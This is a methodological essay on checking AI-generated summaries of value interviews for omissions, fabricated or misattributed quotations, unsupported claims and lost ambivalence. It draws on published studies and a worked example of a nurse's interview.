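| 5 | Colleagues who tell patients everything are not wrong | Okay | Absent | Absent |
| 6 | "I suppose", when asked about autonomy | Okay | Absent | Absent |
| 7 | When the rules run out, she prays, and that decides it | Vital | Absent | Present |
| 8 | She is not sure what an AI system should do | Vital | Absent | Present |

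The check flags the flawed summary and lists five missing vital items. One entry in its report would read "Line 7: when the rules run out, she prays, and that decides it". Such an entry is more useful than a low score because a person can confirm it in seconds and the summarizer can fix the omission. The plainer summary passes, although it leaves out two items.

A lenient checker might count line 3 as covered because the flawed summary mentions the death of Ana's father, but the item is what she asked the doctor to do. The prompt from the clinical study includes a warning to judges about this kind of case, where a note keeps only a "vague shell" of a fact. Specific items make such cases easier to judge. If line 7 on the list said only "religion", a summary that called Ana "a religious nurse" would pass even though it leaves out how she decides.

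The last step is to check individual items, because an average can hide a serious loss. In the clinical pipeline, clean notes captured an average of 95.3% of the listed facts, weighted by importance, and notes with an omission captured 92.9%, so no cutoff separated them well. With false alarms held at 2.1%, a cutoff on this weighted score caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%. Similarly, in a value interview with 27 items, about the number that Wuttke and colleagues counted, losing one item lowers unweighted recall by less than four percentage points, even if that item explains the person's decisions. Recall is still useful for comparing summarizers over many interviews, but it is a poor way to decide whether one summary is safe to use.

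### Telling a harmful omission from a short summary

A checker that flags every missing item would reject nearly every good summary. When Fox and colleagues let their pipeline flag omissions of moderately important facts as well as critical ones, detection rose to 59.0%, but the pipeline also flagged 35.7% of the clean notes. Many of those notes had left out only details that a clinician could do without.

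Lin and colleagues deal with this by judging separately whether something belongs in the summary and whether the summary covers it. They trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's record clinicians would include in their own summaries. A judge model then checks whether a new summary covers the 100 highest-ranked sentences. Two clinicians reviewed the top candidate omissions for 25 admissions without knowing which system produced them. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when a general-purpose language model ranked the sentences.

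There is no comparable stock of trusted summaries of value interviews for training a model. Even if there were, the model would learn the habits of the people who wrote them. If they tended to leave out prayer, the model would learn that prayer does not belong in a summary, and the check would not report it as missing.

A written rubric is more practical. In the clinical study, two models graded the importance of the same details without a rubric, and their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.177). With a rubric, two graders reached 0.662. The models and the set of details also changed, so the rubric may not explain all of the improvement, but the difference is large. Graders using the rubric consider whether a clinician would act differently if the error were left uncorrected, whether the error creates a safety risk, and whether it weakens the record.

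For a value interview, relevance and salience can be adapted into two tests. An item is vital if the intended reader would act differently knowing it, or if the summary would misdescribe how the person thinks without it. Ana's uncertainty about machines passes the first test for a chatbot developer, who might otherwise assume that she wants a machine to follow her example. Her prayer passes the second. Her remark about colleagues arguably passes neither here, but it would be vital in a study of how nurses judge one another, so the items have to be graded again when the purpose changes.

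The grading of each item's importance has to come before anyone reads the summary, because readers are tempted to decide that whatever the summary dropped was unimportant. Sometimes no summarizer can pass because the length limit is too short to fit the vital items.

### Why a summary that passes may still be incomplete

The best method in the clinical study missed almost two thirds of the notes with omissions, so passing the check is weak evidence that a summary is complete. Suppose that 30 of every 100 value summaries lack a vital item, and that the single-prompt method works as well on them as it did on critical clinical facts. It would flag about 18 of the 30 and wrongly flag about 4 of the other 70. The check would be useful, but about 12 of the 78 summaries that passed would still lack a vital item, a rate of about 16% compared with 30% before the check.

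Even these rates may not carry over to other material. When Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial products, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of notes with a verified omission and the prompt flagged 85.1%, but false alarms rose to 22.4% and 44.2%. Some of those false alarms may have been real omissions that the earlier human and model checks had missed. Either way, researchers have to measure the check's error rates on their own interviews, using summaries that people have compared with the full transcripts.

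The item list can also be incomplete. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave open models a list of words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models were much better at judging one word at a time than at listing every word that fit the rule. Across models from 3 to 72 billion parameters, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. When models reviewed a finished list, they still missed omissions, noticing wrongly added entries six to seven times as often as missing ones.

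More capable models that reason first do better. GPT-5.1 almost closed the gap on this task, but the task had a simple rule, and there is no such rule for identifying "everything that Ana conveyed". In the clinical study, models recovered 646 of 650 facts that human authors had listed for consultations they had written. The facts in a scripted medical conversation are probably easier to list than what a person conveys while working out her values aloud. As with human coders, a second list helps, and it should come from a person or a different model. If the same model writes both the list and the summary, and it gives more weight to the first pages of the transcript, it may omit the same late remark from both.

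The pipeline and the prompt also tend to miss facts that survive only in the wrong place. In 57 of the clinical pairs, the main statement of a fact was gone but a restatement remained elsewhere in the note, usually under a different heading. The pipeline flagged none of these, and the prompt flagged 4. A reader who looks only in the expected section will miss the fact, even though the note is arguably complete. A summary of Ana could similarly mention prayer among her hobbies but describe her decisions entirely in terms of autonomy. The closed question should therefore be about the role an item plays in her thinking.

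Finally, this check can't detect inventions, because adding a claim to a summary doesn't remove any of the listed items from it. If the plainer summary kept Ana's uncertainty but also said that she wants AI systems to tell patients everything, it would still contain all six vital items and pass. In a small clinical test with ten made-up additions, the pipeline's coverage score was usually higher for the note with the invention than for the clean one. To catch such a claim, a checker has to start from the summary and look for support in the transcript.

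## Tracing every claim to the transcript

Suppose the plainer summary of Ana's interview did include the claim that she wants AI systems to tell patients everything. A checker looking for support would find only one line about machines, where Ana is unsure what they should do, so the claim is an invented position. Most invented positions take longer to find because they contain something real, such as the interviewer's wording or a remark the person made about one case.

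### How invented positions arise

Some errors begin with a fabricated quotation, words in quotation marks that nobody said. A summary might have Ana say "I have learned to respect every patient's choices", which sounds like her but appears nowhere in the transcript. Models sometimes produce such quotations by presenting their own summary as evidence. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), GPT-4o had to pull supporting excerpts from interviews with 20 people. In one setup, 68 of its 251 excerpts (27%) were interpretive summaries rather than quotations.

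A summary can also attribute a real quotation to the wrong person. *Six reasons why human-led qualitative research is safe from AI… for now*, by the British innovation foundation Nesta, describes a trial of NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents the user uploads. Nesta's researchers gave it interviews about heat pumps, many of them conducted by an AI chatbot over WhatsApp. NotebookLM sometimes attributed one participant's words to another, and the researchers could not find some of its quotations anywhere. They give no counts, so the trial doesn't show how common these errors are.

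When a summarizer sees one transcript at a time, the only speaker besides the interviewee is the interviewer. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked Llama 3.3 70B's summaries of 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant and found at least one invention or distortion in 70.3% of them. They marked strictly, counting even turns that the summary put in the wrong order. The error types include crediting a remark to the wrong speaker and rewriting a question as a statement. Together, these errors would turn an interviewer's question, "Would she call autonomy her deepest value?", into "Autonomy is her deepest value."

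Summaries probably don't often quote the interviewer outright. In the mental health study, only 2 of the 251 excerpts (1%) contained only the interviewer's speech. A summary is more likely to credit the person with an idea that she only said yes to, as a summary of the abortion interview easily could.

A summary can also make a claim broader or firmer than what the person said. Ana asked one doctor to hide one prognosis. A summary that says "Ana believes that families should decide what dying patients hear" turns her request into a rule for everyone. A report on many interviews can also generalize from one person to many, as when NotebookLM presented a single participant's comment as a theme.

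Recent models still overrate passing remarks, at least in scientific articles. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three AI tools 102 articles that mention a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. All three tools identified the 18 articles in which the pattern was important. They also classed it as important in between 40% and 79% of the other 84, which mention it only in passing. Weather research is very different from interviews about values, but a model that makes the same error could easily summarize an offhand "I suppose" about autonomy as "puts autonomy first".

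### The dispute over fabricated quotations

Researchers disagree about how often models fabricate quotations. Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, tested whether Microsoft Copilot could do a thematic analysis, which means finding recurring ideas in a set of texts and supporting them with quotations. They used five health-related datasets whose original researchers had published the data and their analysis. They gave Copilot each dataset all at once, with a single prompt asking for four to eight themes, participant counts and supporting quotations in no more than 800 words. They ran the prompt three times per dataset and checked the first output. They searched the data for each quotation in full, then for any three consecutive words from it and for key words, and called it fabricated if they found nothing similar.

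On average, Copilot had fabricated 57.5% of the quotations in an output and altered another 6.5%. The results varied enormously, however. One output contained 14 quotations, all accurate. In another, Copilot had fabricated seven of the eight quotations and altered the last. Copilot also took most of its themes and quotations from the first two or three pages, although some of the datasets ran to more than 150 pages. (In a correction published that November, the researchers replaced the supplementary tables that list the quotations, but they did not revise the rates in the article.)

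One example in the article suggests where some of the fabrications came from. Copilot presented "Workforce immigration is identified as an existential issue" as a quotation, but it sounds much more like a report about interviews than a person talking. As in the mental health study, the model had probably put quotation marks around its own summary.

On average, the researchers also could not trace 14.8% of the quotations in the published human analyses. Some of those quotations may be genuine, because the released data for one paper included only 15 of its 54 interviews.

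In *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, De Paoli (2025) replied that the experiment was badly designed. He argued that models do poorly when they receive too much text at once and have to carry out every stage of an analysis in one go. To show this, he reanalyzed the dataset on which Copilot had done badly, a set of interviews with parents who have traits of borderline personality disorder and with practitioners who support such parents. GPT-4o read one interview at a time and produced short labels, each with a quotation. In later steps it merged duplicates and grouped the labels into themes. De Paoli checked 21 of the 273 quotations and traced all 21 to the transcripts, although GPT-4o had left words out of four.

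| | Copilot experiment | GPT-4o reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the runs | September 2024 | December 2025 |
| Material | Five datasets | One of the same five |
| Input | The whole dataset | One interview at a time |
| Instructions | One prompt for the whole analysis | A separate prompt for each stage |
| Quotations checked | All, about 58 | 21 of 273 |
| Fabricated | 57.5% on average | None found |

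The two experiments differ in too many ways to show whether the model, the amount of text, the staged prompts, or all of these explain the different results. De Paoli's sample is also small. If he drew it at random, finding no fabrications in 21 quotations is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 13%, because $1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 0.13$. He checked only one dataset, and he checked whether the quotations existed, not whether they supported the labels GPT-4o attached to them.

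*From Transcripts to Themes* (Bakharia, Shibani and colleagues, 2025) makes his explanation more plausible. The researchers also worked through one transcript at a time, using 20 focus groups in which students talked about generative AI. They found that 8.3% of GPT-4's quotations and 7.7% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did not exactly match the transcript. They attributed these mismatches to small discrepancies, such as different punctuation or a missing filler word ("like"), and did not count any as inventions. They had trouble getting smaller open models to extract quotations at all.

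A series of workshops in 2025 had less reassuring results. Paine's *What happens when you run the same AI qualitative research synthesis prompt 30 times?* (2025) describes 31 researchers running an identical prompt on the same transcripts with GPT-4o. All 31 found misquoted or fabricated data. Paine's later summary, *What can we learn from running qualitative analysis 129 times on an LLM?*, covers four models and reports fabrication and misattribution with all of them. Participants felt that validating the output properly was more work than doing the analysis themselves. Neither page gives an error rate, so we can't tell from the workshops whether 57.5% is typical.

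The procedure matters a great deal for value interviews. Summarizing one person's transcript at a time resembles what De Paoli did. Uploading a folder of transcripts to a chatbot and asking what people value is closer to the Copilot experiment, and is likely to produce some false quotations. The models in these studies are all old now, and newer ones copy text much more accurately.

### Real quotations that do not support the claim

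A model can copy a quotation exactly and still attach it to a claim that the quotation does not support. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 questions about guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Each model had to back every claim with an exact quotation from the guidelines. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so for 98.0% of its claims and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for 98.3%. The quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims from Opus 5 and 75.6% of those from GPT-5.4. The highest rate of full support among the 14 models was 78.3%, for GPT-5 mini.

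In nearly all the other cases, the quotation supported part of the claim and the model had added a detail. For example, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but the quotation gave only the dose and the purpose. Much less often, models stated a recommendation more strongly than the guideline did or applied it to more people. Of the 401 claims that Opus 5 backed with an exact but insufficient quotation, the judge model classed 347 as having an added detail, 40 as too strong and 9 as too broad.

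The guideline sections supported most of the added details. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search those sections for the missing evidence, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1% for Opus 5 and 92.7% for GPT-5.4. Someone checking a value summary should therefore look for a better line in the transcript before calling a claim invented. A true claim with a bad citation doesn't lower precision, but it wastes the checker's time.

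The same study points to two easy ways to get better citations. One is to keep claims short. The quotations fully supported 59.3% of Opus 5's claims under 25 words but only 28.1% of those with 35 words or more. The other is to tell the model that the quotation must support every point in the claim, which helped most models to some degree.

Citations to whole documents can also fail to support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined references to scientific papers in three models' answers to biomedical research questions. One judge model classified 15.9% of the references to real papers as not supporting the claim, and another classified 10.6% that way. Both had only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support elsewhere in the papers.

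None of these rates carries over directly to interviews. A transcript is shorter than a set of guidelines, so the right passage is easier to find, but people often don't say exactly what they value, whereas recommendations in guidelines are explicit. In their interview study of safety culture, Steijn and colleagues could not trace two of 34 claims, but that sample is too small to estimate a rate from.

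### Checking a claim line by line

A span citation points from a claim to the exact transcript lines that are supposed to support it. The check has six steps:

1. Number every line of the transcript, including the interviewer's questions, and label each with its speaker.
2. Split the summary into separate claims, and require line numbers and a quotation for each.
3. Search the cited lines for the exact words of the quotation.
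4. Confirm that the interviewee spoke them.
5. Decide whether the cited lines, read with the question that prompted them, support the whole claim.
6. Read the surrounding lines, and any others on the same subject, for anything that changes the meaning.

Code can number the lines, reject any claim without a citation, match the quotations to the transcript and read the speaker labels. A model or a person has to split the summary into claims. The last two steps need judgment, though software can help by showing the relevant lines next to the claim.

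When the model supplies both line numbers and a quotation, a mismatch between them reveals an error. If it gave only line numbers, software could print those lines and no quotation could be false, but a wrong number would look just like a right one.

Exact matching should ignore trivial differences. Zhang and colleagues converted everything to lower case and standardized quotation marks, dashes and spacing before comparing. Looser matching is risky. To allow for small slips, Bakharia and colleagues used fuzzy matching, which accepts a quotation if it is similar enough to the original. Ana's fifth line is "Some of my colleagues tell patients everything. I don't think they're wrong." If a model drops "don't", the quotation reverses her meaning. The usual similarity score for Bakharia and colleagues' algorithm is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both texts.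 Here that is 2 × 70 / (76 + 70), or 0.96, so a 95% threshold would accept the quotation.

Shortened quotations need care for the same reason. De Paoli defends the four that GPT-4o shortened on the grounds that researchers also tighten quotations when they write up results. But in the example he prints, GPT-4o cut more than a dozen words from the middle of a sentence without marking the omission. Doing the same to Ana's first two lines could produce "Patients deserve the truth always", which uses only her words but leaves out "nearly".

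Zhang and colleagues allowed quotations with an ellipsis if the pieces appeared in the source in the same order, but their software didn't check pieces shorter than ten characters. That is sensible for medical guidelines, but in a value interview it could leave a "not" or a "nearly" unchecked. It's safer to require unbroken quotations and let the model cite two when a claim depends on two passages.

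Here is the check on "Ana puts patient autonomy first". The model might cite either the interviewer's question before line 6 or Ana's reply:

| | Citing the question | Citing the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "her deepest value" | "I suppose" |
| Exact words found? | Yes | Yes |
| Spoken by Ana? | No, by the interviewer | Yes |
| Supports the claim? | Not as evidence of Ana's view | No, she only half agrees to a suggestion |
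| Other relevant lines | | In line 3, she had a dying man's prognosis hidden from him |

The claim fails either way. Citing the question and the reply together supports it slightly better, but the speaker labels show that Ana never uses the word "autonomy". Software can check for this by listing the words in a claim that occur only in the interviewer's lines. It will raise some false alarms, because a good summary often rewords things, but a person can dismiss those quickly. A version of the claim that quotes her "I suppose" along with the question passes every step.

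The flawed summary's claim that her father's death "taught her balance" passes more of the checks. A model could cite line 3 for it. Those words are in the transcript and Ana said them, so the claim fails only at the support step. Ramnath and colleagues found that explanations and remarks from outside the conversation occurred mostly at the end of summaries, often because the model had closed with its own comment. This claim also comes at the end, so the last sentence of a summary deserves an extra check.

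The surrounding lines matter even when the cited line seems clear. Ana's line "Patients deserve the truth" fully supports the claim that she thinks patients deserve the truth, but she limits it in the next line. A limit can also come much later, as in the abortion interview, where the participant set her condition about Christian users only near the end. The item list already records which lines qualify or conflict with one another, so the checker knows which ones to read together.

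### Who should judge whether a line supports a claim

A judge model can do a first check of whether quotations support a claim, if the question it is given is narrow enough. Zhang and colleagues gave their judge one claim, its quotations and the question the model had been answering. Two of the researchers labeled 70 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa was 0.86 and 0.81 between the judge and each researcher, and 0.85 between the two researchers).

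Judges did much worse when they had to find errors in a summary of a whole conversation. Ramnath and colleagues tested four judges and averaged each one's success rates at catching errors and at passing error-free text, so guessing would score about 50%. For whole summaries, the best judge scored 72.9% on wrongly attributed remarks and only 55.0% on changes of meaning. The researchers suspect that the models tolerated larger changes than the strict annotators did.

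The gap between the two studies probably has several causes, including that medical guidelines are more explicit than chats and that the judges were different models. Still, asking a judge about one claim at a time seems more reliable than asking about a whole summary, and the clinical study found the same for omissions. A judge of value summaries should also see the interviewer's question. Claims about what someone puts first, or how firmly she believes it, are best left to a human judge.

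Whoever makes the judgments, the project should keep a record of each claim, the lines cited for it and the verdict. *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (Lu, Rodriguez-Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) introduces a free tool that saves the prompt, input and output for every piece of text a model analyzes. In one test, GPT-5.2 counted 43 or 44 mentions of ethics review boards in 23 interviews, while the original study had reported 33. Because the tool had saved the passage behind each mention, researchers could check whether the model had overcounted or the original study had missed some.

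These records can also show when a model has drawn mostly on the beginning of a text, as Copilot did. *Proud consultant moment* (2025) reports that a participant in one of Paine's workshops noticed Claude 3.5 Sonnet had quoted only from the first quarter of her transcripts. This was one run, and Paine says it may have been a coincidence. If the lines are numbered, researchers can count the citations from each quarter of every transcript to check for a pattern.

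### When the quotations are real and the summary is still wrong

The diabetes-care study in *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* shows how much can go wrong after the quotations have been verified. Software retrieved relevant excerpts from 167 interviews at 12 health centers, and GPT-4o answered questions about them in bullet points, each required to contain a one-sentence summary and a quotation. A script then checked the quotations against the transcripts. In the researchers' early trials, requiring a quotation for every statement had reduced made-up content.

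The researchers then compared GPT-4o's work with their own analysis of six interviews. Even when both had picked the same quotation, GPT-4o often overgeneralized it, writing as if one person's remark described the entire health center. The script couldn't detect this because the quotation itself was accurate. The researchers attribute the problem partly to giving the model only disconnected excerpts, while the human analyst had read every transcript from the center. They don't report a rate. A current model can read a whole ten-minute interview at once, which should help with context, but Zhang's results suggest that newer models still write claims that go beyond what their quotations support.

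An exact quotation can also mislead within a single interview. Ana says, "When the rules run out, I pray, and that decides it", which describes only cases that her rules don't cover. If the model quotes only "I pray, and that decides it", she seems to make all her decisions by praying. Software that always displays the whole line makes such a cut easy to see.

The researchers noticed two other biases that a line-by-line check would miss. GPT-4o emphasized what the health centers were doing well and underreported their problems, which the researchers called a positivity bias. To counter this, they paired each question with another about challenges and barriers. Qualitative researchers have long done something similar by looking for cases that don't fit. GPT-4o also gave too much weight to any examples in a question, so the team asked those questions again without the examples.

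Both remedies take little work to adapt and use. After asking a model what Ana values in talking to patients, a researcher can ask when she sets those values aside. If the prompt offers "such as honesty, compassion or autonomy" as examples, the researcher should run it again without them, since the model might include autonomy in the summary because the prompt mentioned it. The study doesn't measure how much either remedy helped.

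Counter-questions can themselves lead a model to invent doubts. When researchers at Nesta asked NotebookLM how groups of participants differed, it produced distinct themes for every group, sometimes by attributing to one group a feeling that people across the whole sample had expressed. Telling it not to make up patterns helped but did not solve the problem. The prompt should therefore allow the answer "she mentions none", and any doubt the model reports should go through the same six steps as other claims.

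A positivity bias is hard to catch by checking one claim at a time, because every claim can be true. Suppose a summary says only that Ana thinks patients nearly always deserve the truth and that she doesn't fault colleagues who tell them everything. The transcript fully supports both claims, with exact quotations from the right speaker. A reader would still picture a nurse who has never hidden a prognosis from anyone, and the checker needs the item list to notice that the summary leaves out her father.

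## Checking that ambivalence survives

A summary can mislead even when each statement in it matches the right line of the interview. For example, a summary might say, "Ana thinks patients deserve the truth, although she once asked a doctor to hide her dying father's prognosis from him." Both statements are accurate, but "although she once" makes the request sound like a lapse, and Ana says she would do the same again. To catch this, a checker has to examine how the summary connects the two statements as well as whether each is accurate.

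### Ambivalence and its neighbors

Ambivalence is easy to confuse with uncertainty, with a conditional view and with a change of mind. Suppose the interviewer had asked Ana whether nurses should always tell dying patients the truth. She might have given any of these answers:

| | Possible answer | What a chatbot developer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalence | "They have a right to know, and I couldn't do it to my father. I've never squared the two." | Have the chatbot present both considerations without ranking them |
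| Uncertainty | "I don't know. I've never worked on a ward like that." | Ask nurses who have |
| Conditional view | "Yes, unless the patient has asked not to hear." | Write the condition into the rule |
| Change of mind | "I said yes earlier. Now that I think about my father, no." | Use the later answer |

"Ana has mixed views on telling dying patients the truth" would pass as a summary of all four, but it would not help the developer in any of them.

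One way to tell ambivalence from a conditional view, uncertainty, or a change of mind is to consider what would settle the question for the speaker. A person with a conditional view can decide once she knows the facts of the case. An uncertain person might decide after learning more. An ambivalent person can know everything about the case and still feel pulled both ways. Someone who has changed her mind has already decided, and the order of the transcript shows which view she holds now.

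In the abortion interview that Klingefjord and colleagues printed, the participant had changed her mind years earlier. Near the end of the interview, she added a condition about Christian users. She can look ambivalent, but a summary that called her "conflicted about abortion" would be wrong.

Ana is a harder case. She may hold a conditional view, with her father as the exception that "nearly always" allows for, but she never explains what set him apart. It could be that he was family, that he was dying, or that she thought he couldn't bear the news. The interviewer could have found out by asking whether she would hide a stranger's prognosis. Since it didn't ask, she gave no explanation, and the summary shouldn't include one. Whoever writes the item list should note the type of each conflict and must be allowed to answer "unclear".

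### Picking a side, or retreating to the middle

A summarizer can lose ambivalence by reporting only one side, as in "Ana believes patients deserve the truth." This is easy to catch with the item list, because the summary leaves out her father. A summarizer can also replace both sides with a bland statement, as in "Ana balances honesty with compassion." This is harder to catch because it sounds fair and seems to cover everything, but a reader can't tell from it that she ever asked a doctor to hide anything.

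Language models do both when people use them as writing assistants. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had 100 people in the US write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of those 55, 28 generated little or none of their text with it, and 27 relied on it heavily. GPT-4o then labeled each essay as for, against or neutral.

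The abstract reports "a nearly 70% increase" in neutral essays. In relative terms, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among the people who wrote without a model. If 40% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would have been. The reported increase does not mean that the model turned 70% of opinionated writers neutral, although a looser sentence in the paper's introduction could be read that way.

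Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People without a firm opinion may have been happier to let it write for them, and their essays might have come out neutral anyway. Comparing all 55 with the 45 would avoid this problem. The label is also crude, since a writer who is torn and a writer who says nothing definite could both count as neutral. The result is still a reason to watch for bland, noncommittal summaries, including summaries of people with firm views.

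In a second experiment, the models more often took a side. Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. An expert had commented on each draft, and the students had revised their drafts themselves. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model. On the whole, the models' revisions moved toward supporting self-driving cars.

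Two of the printed examples show how this happens. One student had written that since the perks don't outweigh the cons, "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Asked to revise for grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the *drawbacks* don't outweigh the *benefits*, which reverses the comparison, and it dropped "perhaps". Another student had listed four objections before concluding that the benefits outweighed them. GPT-5 mini, asked for a general revision, reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

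### The narrator who has already understood

Personal stories are closer to value interviews than essays are. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) gave 300 such stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stories averaged 244 words and included Reddit posts, written recollections and transcripts of oral histories. Each model rewrote each story under three prompts: improve it while preserving its meaning, simply rewrite it, and improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone".

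Among other things, van Nuenen counted words and phrases that show how a narrator relates to the events. The changes below are in standard deviations, averaged over the three models:

| Feature | "Improve" prompt | Voice-preserving prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract nouns, such as "realization" | +0.58 | About three quarters of the shift gone |
| Retrospective framing, such as "looking back" | +0.49 | Still increased |
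| Causal connectives, such as "because" | −0.47 | Still decreased |
| Clauses with verbs of action or perception | −0.31 | Almost no change (−0.01) |

Van Nuenen reads the rewritten narrator as someone who has already understood what happened to her. The flawed summary of Ana's interview presents her the same way. It ends with a lesson and an abstract noun, "her father's death taught her balance", which implies that she is no longer ambivalent.

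If summarizing works like rewriting, asking a model to preserve Ana's voice might restore what she did but leave the lesson in. It could even add a lesson. In one voice-preserving rewrite, Claude inserted "Something inside me shifted" into a story whose narrator had only become worried about a stranger. A more specific instruction, such as "do not add a lesson or a resolution that the person did not state", seems more promising, but these experiments didn't test such an instruction.

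Van Nuenen also checked whether the rewrites kept the content, by scoring how similar they were in meaning to the originals. The averages were 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts, and van Nuenen concludes that the models mostly changed style. But such a score is too coarse for checking ambivalence. The student's sentence about perks and cons would probably score as very similar to Claude Haiku's reversed version, because both discuss the same things in nearly the same words.

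Both studies examine rewriting and help with writing, so their numbers don't apply to interview summaries. A summarizer has to cut far more than an editor does, which gives it more chances to drop one side of a person's ambivalence. But it also writes in the third person and hasn't been asked to improve the story, which may reduce the risk. One reason for concern is that the oral histories, the closest material to interview transcripts, showed the strongest style changes of any source in van Nuenen's sample.

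### How Anthropic coded mixed feelings in 80,508 interviews

A project with thousands of interviews usually turns them into categories and counts, and this step can lose ambivalence even if every individual summary is good. *What 81,000 people want from AI* is a useful case because Anthropic coded different parts of the same interviews in different ways. Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users in 159 countries and 70 languages over one week in December 2025, and Claude-based classifiers then sorted each interview.

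The classifier assigned each person one primary category for what they wanted. "Professional excellence" was the most common at 18.8%, and "time freedom" accounted for 11.1%. An office worker in Colombia said that AI made them more efficient at work, which last Tuesday had let them cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks. That answer could fit either category. Many people similarly moved from productivity to family during the interview, so the ranking depends partly on how the classifier handled their answers. Using one category per person makes the chart add up to 100%, but the chart doesn't show when someone wants two competing things.

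For worries, the classifier could assign several categories to each person, and people voiced 2.3 on average. This keeps more of what each person said, but it doesn't record how strongly they felt about each worry. Unreliability was the most common worry, at 26.7%, but Anthropic notes that for many people it accompanied other concerns and was not the main one.

Anthropic also rated each transcript's overall sentiment toward AI from 1 to 7 and counted 5 or above as positive. A middle score could mean that a person is torn or doesn't care.

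The design preserves ambivalence best through five tensions, each pairing a benefit of AI with a related harm. Classifiers recorded separately whether a person discussed the benefit and whether they discussed the harm, anywhere in the interview, and whether they spoke from experience or expectation. A lawyer in Israel who saves time by having AI review contracts, but fears losing the ability to read without it, can therefore be counted under both the benefit and the harm.

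People raised both sides 1.6 to 3.0 times as often as the baseline, meaning how often the two would coincide if they were unrelated:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share raising both}}{\text{share raising the benefit} \times \text{share raising the harm}}$$

The published figures for emotional support illustrate a ratio of 3.0. Of the people interviewed, 16% raised emotional support as a benefit, 12% raised emotional dependence as a harm, and 22% raised at least one of the two. About 6% therefore raised both (16 + 12 − 22), compared with about 2% if the two were unrelated (0.16 × 0.12). So half of the people who worried about dependence also valued the support, but they were a small minority of everyone interviewed.

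### Did the interview create the tensions?

The interviewer asked about hopes first, then whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Anthropic acknowledges that this order may have led people to dwell on tensions, but replies that the effect should then have been about equally strong for all five of them, and it wasn't. It adds that people excited about emotional support worried more about becoming dependent on it than about being denied it, although one might expect enthusiasts to defend what they like.

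The argument from unevenness is weaker than it looks, because the ratio has a ceiling that depends on how common each side is. It can't exceed 1 divided by the larger share:

| Tension | Raised benefit | Raised harm | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning / cognitive atrophy | 33% | 17% | 3.0 |
| Better decisions / unreliability | 22% | 37% | 2.7 |
| Emotional support / dependence | 16% | 12% | 6.3 |
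| Saving time / illusory productivity | 50% | 18% | 2.0 |
| Economic empowerment / displacement | 28% | 18% | 3.6 |

Half of all interviewees mentioned saving time, so that pair could never have reached a ratio of 3.0, however torn people were. This limit explains some of the unevenness but not all of it, since the economic pair could have reached 3.6 and still had the weakest link of the five, with a correlation of 0.16 against an average of 0.25. The wording of the question could also produce uneven results. Someone who has just described AI as a comfort and is then asked what would run contrary to that will naturally think of dependence.

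Some evidence does favor Anthropic's view. According to the essay *What do you want from AI?*, the study's appendix gives an average correlation between benefit and harm of 0.20 in accounts based on experience and only 0.07 in accounts based on expectation. Question order was the same for both, so it doesn't easily explain the gap. A future study could settle the matter by asking a random half of participants about their worries first.

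Even with the order randomized, a person can raise both sides without being ambivalent. If a freelancer says that she built her business with AI and that it may put translators out of work, the classifier would count her on both sides of the economic tension even if she doesn't feel torn. People who talk more also mention more topics, which raises the ratio for any pair. Anthropic could check for this by calculating the ratio for mismatched pairs, such as learning and job loss. To measure ambivalence itself, the classifier would also need to label whether the person connects the two sides and leaves the tension between them unresolved.

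A classifier that answers such a question needs testing on people who are torn. Anthropic's main write-up gives no accuracy figures for the classifiers in this study. For its June 2025 study of support and companionship chats, Anthropic labeled some conversations by hand and refined its definitions and prompts until Claude agreed with the human labelers more than 80% of the time. A similar test would be useful here, but an overall agreement rate could hide poor performance on people with mixed views if they were a small part of the sample.

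Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) later used the same interviews to study jobs and productivity. It reports that 42% of respondents gave no clear indication of how AI affected their productivity. Reporting unclear answers as unclear is good practice when coding values too. The researchers also warn that Claude inferred many details, such as occupation, from passing remarks, and that surveys should confirm the findings by asking people directly.

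### Three questions for each conflict

The item list marks where one thing a person said conflicts with another. For each of those conflicts, a checker can ask:

1. Does the summary keep both sides?
2. Does it keep how strongly the person holds each one?
3. Does it leave the conflict as unsettled as she left it?

In Ana's case, the conflict is between lines 1 and 3. Line 2 gives the strength of one side ("nearly always") and line 4 the strength of the other ("I would do the same again"). Here are four summaries of it:

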